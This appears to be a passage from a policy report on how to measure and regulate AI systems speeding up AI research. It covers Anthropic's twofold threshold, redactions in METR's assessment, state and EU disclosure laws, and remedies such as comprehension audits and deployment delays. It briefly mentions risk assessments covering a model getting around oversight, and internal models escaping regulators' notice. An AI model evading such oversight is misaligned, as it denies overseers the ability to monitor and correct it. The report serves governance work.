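A company could deal with this uncertainty by setting an earlier threshold with milder consequences. Anthropic's policy mentions possibly adding thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, had already proposed warning signs tied to software progress becoming three times as fast. Software progress here means improvement from better methods, not from more chips.

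In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace of overall progress takes three normal years' worth of efficiency gains in one year. That is the same acceleration as Forethought's sign, threefold faster software progress. But if software normally accounts for only a third of progress, tripling its pace makes overall progress 1.67 times as fast, so Forethought's sign would appear before overall progress had doubled.

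Even with a measure of software progress, a company would have to separate the effect of AI from the effect of extra chips for experiments, which also help researchers find better methods.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Most considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about whether regulators should set concrete limits, or "red lines". Almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent.

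Anthropic's experience gives the doubters a good argument. The company chose a specific number, revised the definition twice in five months, and still got an estimate that nobody could confidently place on either side of the threshold. But the number was useful because it let METR point out that 1.97 is hardly "less than two" in any meaningful sense. METR could not have done that if the policy had referred only to "substantial" acceleration.

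A company could keep the numerical threshold and specify in advance which index and baseline it will use and how much doubt it will accept. For example, it could promise to tighten security once it sees at least a one-in-four chance that the rate of progress has doubled. Under that rule, it would probably have had to act in August, when the central estimate was just below two.

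## Who sees the internal evidence

Outsiders can't check whether a company has followed such a rule without seeing the evidence behind its estimate. The company largely decides who sees that evidence, which is one reason methods for measuring acceleration are still crude.

The most useful records are also the ones competitors would most want to see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material the company can't publish. Suppose Heron's company published how much computing power went into each training run and how much each run improved the model. Outsiders could then distinguish gains from better methods from gains from more computing power, but competitors could see which of the company's research choices had worked.

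Companies also choose which figures to release. Anthropic has reported how much of its research Claude leads, and OpenAI has reported how long its agents run, but nobody can convert one figure into the other. OpenAI called its measurements preliminary and hoped that sharing them would help the field move towards common standards. It also said it would balance openness against protecting security and proprietary information.

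Those standards don't exist yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She was writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but claims about acceleration have the same problem. METR's ratio for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices for which there is no standard. A voluntary standard, AEF-1, covers evaluators' independence and access. According to Bodkin and colleagues, it doesn't require access to a company's development process or to the people building its systems, who hold much of the evidence on acceleration.

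Finally, companies haven't committed to do anything when a published figure reaches a certain level. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed values at which its metrics would trigger limits. Anthropic's twofold threshold does have consequences, but the policy doesn't tie it to a particular metric. If Anthropic had promised to pause some work once Claude led half of its research, people would have a much stronger reason to argue about how to calculate that share.

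### Redactions in METR's assessment

METR saw far more of Anthropic's internal data than outsiders usually do, but Anthropic kept most of the best evidence out of the published assessment. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR shared its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

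Mowshowitz points out that the cuts included the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers know that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration but can't check its reasoning. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier agreement with seemingly worse terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic asked for only minor changes, nothing was redacted, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But they had seen only the company's internal risk report, while the acceleration team had seen training data and interviewed researchers, and a company may want to cut more when an evaluator has seen more.

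A report without redactions can also leave out a lot of evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions to comment on in Anthropic's February risk report, but the risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because publishing a faster way to do research could cause more of the acceleration that METR was trying to measure. But it applies much better to a training method, which would help a rival directly, than to a model's index score or the date staff first used the model, which would mostly show a rival how far behind it is.

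METR was able to publish index scores, which let a forum user refit them with a jump and get a lower ratio. Outsiders can't do the same for METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, although that estimate matters just as much for Anthropic's threshold.

Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Companies could then copy one another's safety practices, scientists with less to gain from speed could help set standards, and readers could tell which evaluators were thorough. The first benefit conflicts with Anthropic's wish to withhold details that would help a competitor copy a research method, but the other two apply fully. Cotra accepts that evaluators must leave some things out to protect intellectual property.

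Politicians have also asked for the missing evidence. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White refused to give the committee the full report or the omitted information, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

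Anthropic's stated reason is much weaker against a confidential request, since a parliamentary committee doesn't train AI models. The company could still worry about leaks, and the committee would need technical advisers to understand the material, but a committee can manage both problems. Byrne conceded that Anthropic had a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material. In the United States, Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

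### What the law requires

Three sets of rules already deal with internal use: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Kwon and Casper compared them as they stood in January 2026. The table shows what a large frontier company must send regulators under each.

| Law | What the company reports | When | Does it cover acceleration? |
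|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Confidential summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every quarter | Only where the company treats it as a catastrophic risk |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Confidential summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every quarter | Only where the company treats it as a catastrophic risk |
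| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act and Code | High-level description of its safety processes | Standing document | Only as part of the company's work on systemic risk |
| EU AI Act and Code | Serious incidents | At any point in a model's life | No |

The two state laws are nearly identical on most of these points. Both require a company to publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must review its assessments when it decides to release a model or to use it "extensively internally". It must also review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require a report within 24 hours.

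New York and California find out about problems in different ways. New York requires large developers to register with its Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and to renew the registration every two years. California has no register, but it protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report concerns, and requires companies to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

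If these rules covered Heron's company, the public would get a transparency report when Heron went on sale on 15 May. Regulators might learn about Heron earlier, from a confidential quarterly summary, if the company thought its internal use of Heron was extensive enough to assess. The company would not have to disclose in either document how fast Osprey was progressing.

That omission matters because a company can judge catastrophic risk to be low even while its research is accelerating greatly, as Anthropic may have done in August. The company could then give a regulator an accurate summary of that judgement without mentioning the acceleration.

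The EU's rules are harder to interpret. The AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and Kwon and Casper think this covers most models that staff use for real work. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but they think a company developing commercial models shouldn't qualify. Companies that sign the Code agree to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life and to evaluate it again after certain changes, such as an increase in computing power.

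It is less clear what regulators then receive. The Code requires a detailed Model Report when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a purely internal model, regulators would mainly get the high-level description in the table. But they argue that building a model into an internal system can count as placing it on the market. If so, the detailed report would seem to be due as well. Maheshwari and colleagues read the Code and both state laws as requiring risk reports on internal use, and offer companies a single format meant to satisfy all three.

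### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses that these laws share to different degrees. One is unclear scope. Neither state defines "extensive" internal use, so whether use is extensive could depend on how many people use a model, how long they have used it, or how much the company relies on its output. At an AI company, the same work can also count as both use and development. Heron's first week of writing experiments might be a trial of the model or the start of its regular use.

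Another gap arises because internal systems keep changing between fixed assessment points. If a company judges each change to be minor, it doesn't have to disclose any of them, even when together they have made a model much more capable. The EU's rules depend less on fixed dates because a significant change can trigger a new assessment, but the company still decides which changes are significant.

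The hardest gap to close is regulators' lack of information. When a company sells a model, customers, journalists and rivals notice what it can do, but they don't see this when the company only uses the model internally. The state laws require summaries instead of test results, and neither law gives regulators a technical way to check the summaries. New York's register lists the companies to watch but not the models they have. Incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong, and faster research may not involve an incident.

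A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give the Department of Energy much deeper access, allowing officials to demand a model's code, training data and weights. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so its ban on deploying without complying doesn't cover a model used only inside the company. Officials would also need to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could run a powerful internal model for years in breach of the bill without anyone finding out, unless an employee spoke up.

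### Remedies compared

Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to close these gaps. Some would provide more information about how much AI research is speeding up, while others would slow or stop certain work without measuring the speedup.

| Remedy | What it would reveal or stop | Main cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure lists | The same basic facts about internal use at every company | Collecting and publishing records | The most informative records are trade secrets |
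| Confidential reports to government | Sensitive records, to officials only | Secure storage and technical staff | The public can't check the officials' conclusions |
| Evaluators inside companies | Much more evidence, to a few specialists | Months of scarce experts' time | The company can still redact their findings |
| Compulsory public tracking | Trends at every company | Continuous measurement | Nobody has agreed what to track |
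| Comprehension audits | Stops work that no responsible person understands | Time of auditors and researchers | They don't measure pace |
| Compulsory delay | Keeps a new model out of AI research for a set time | Slower research, possibly including safety research | It gives an advantage to anyone not bound by it |

In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a list of what companies should disclose about their internal use of models. Such a list makes it harder for a company to publish only flattering figures. Even a very short list would help outsiders detect acceleration. If companies published an index score for every model in wide internal use, along with the date staff first got the model, outsiders could do much of the slope analysis themselves. In the earlier example of Heron's company, the scores and dates for two unreleased models were enough to favour a lasting change over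 a single jump.

Even so, it would be hard to tell from the scores how much of the change AI had caused. Companies might also start tuning models to the index once they had to publish the results. A list is only useful if somebody can check that it's complete, since a company could leave out a model it described as experimental.

Companies could confidentially send regulators more information than they would publish. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest this for most information about insider threats, meaning employees who might misuse a model. A regulator could also ask how much computing power each training run used, without sharing the answer with competitors.

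California and New York's quarterly summaries are a start on such a system. To track acceleration with them, the states would have to ask for the underlying data and hire people who could analyse it. Other industries accept much closer inspection. Kwon and Casper mention the US nuclear regulator, which keeps inspectors at power plants with live access to monitoring data, and the drug regulator, which sees trial protocols before testing begins. Outside scientists still couldn't challenge a regulator's analysis if the data were confidential, and METR's experience suggests that the analysis would involve a lot of judgement.

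In October 2026, Anthropic announced it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a place to work. SecureBio and Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators. Anthropic had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

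Outside evaluation is probably the best available way to learn whether AI is speeding up AI research, because evaluators can question staff and follow up on odd results. But it is slow, with METR's assessment taking eleven weeks, and few organisations could do the same work. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, but they still depend on it for access, which gives those who want to be invited back some reason to soften their criticism.

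Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Redactions make it much harder for others to repeat an evaluator's work. A company could partly fix this by giving a second team the same private records and asking it to reach its own conclusion before seeing the first team's. If both teams put AI's share of the acceleration near 80%, readers who can't see the evidence would have more reason to trust the figure.

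OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It proposed this in a policy blueprint and repeated the proposal in its September report on research acceleration. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, at about the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown.

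A legal requirement has an advantage over voluntary disclosure, because no company has to reveal its figures while its rivals keep theirs secret, though the leader would still reveal more than the others. But OpenAI didn't propose a metric or a threshold for action. If each company could choose its own measure, companies might only publish more of what they already do. OpenAI says that the amount of code is easy to count but hard to interpret, and that measures closer to research progress are harder to develop and validate.

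Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, according to White. Today's measure of the pace of progress is too imprecise for regulators to enforce such a limit. If the limit were twice the old pace, the analyses METR considered reasonable would put Anthropic anywhere from well under it to far over it. To narrow that range, regulators would need to see the kind of evidence that Anthropic has withheld from Parliament.

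Bodkin and colleagues avoid the measurement problem with comprehension audits, which test whether people still understand the research. An auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to a training method, and studies it without telling the people responsible. Those people then get too little notice to catch up on what they don't know before a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, where they have to explain the design, the code and the decisions behind the work without AI's help. They aren't expected to explain why a model behaves as it does, since often nobody in the field can.

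If they fail, the company must pause any release, internal or external, of systems that depend on the work until they can show that they understand it. Repeated failures would lead to stricter measures, such as withdrawing systems already released. Neither outcome should count against individual staff in performance reviews, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to hide what they don't know.

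The number of audits depends on how common the problem is. If auditors choose pieces of work at random and a share f of them would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n audits is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, that chance falls to 58%, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. A small audit programme can therefore detect a general loss of understanding but could easily miss a few badly understood systems. Auditors could improve their chances by choosing work that shows signs of weak review.

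The proposal responds to a real change in how people work. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. But a company whose staff understood everything could double its pace and still pass every audit, so the audits would limit acceleration only where people's understanding couldn't keep up. That may be where acceleration is most dangerous. Auditors would also need nearly as much expertise as the researchers, and two competent auditors might disagree about what counts as adequate understanding.

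According to Bodkin and colleagues, Lifland and colleagues (2026) propose a mandatory delay before a company may use a model for AI research, along with limits on computing power for capabilities research. The delay would directly address the problem of models affecting research before anyone has assessed them. Heron finished training at the end of January, and its company designated it on 1 May. With a three-month delay, the company would have started using Heron for research at about the time of its designation instead of three months earlier.

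A lag between finishing a model and using it internally could have little effect on the pace of research. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months, and each one speeds up its research by 5%. With a three-month lag, its researchers always work with the second-newest model, so their research is about 5% slower than it would be without the lag. The pace still rises with each model, but three months later. A lag would matter much more before a large jump in ability, when testing would teach the company the most but it would also gain the most by skipping the tests.

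The company would also have less evidence during the wait, because much of what it knows about a model's research ability comes from staff using the model. It might allow a small, closely supervised trial, but then someone would have to decide when the trial had become ordinary research. Safety researchers would need the new model too, and an exemption for them could end up covering a lot of other work.

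Researchers would also keep using older models in the meantime. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, its researchers quickly found other uses for most of the freed chips. A company that keeps retraining a model would also need to know which changes restart the waiting period. Staff might never get to use an up-to-date model if every change did, but restarting it only for major changes would mean the company could introduce a much stronger model through a series of small updates.
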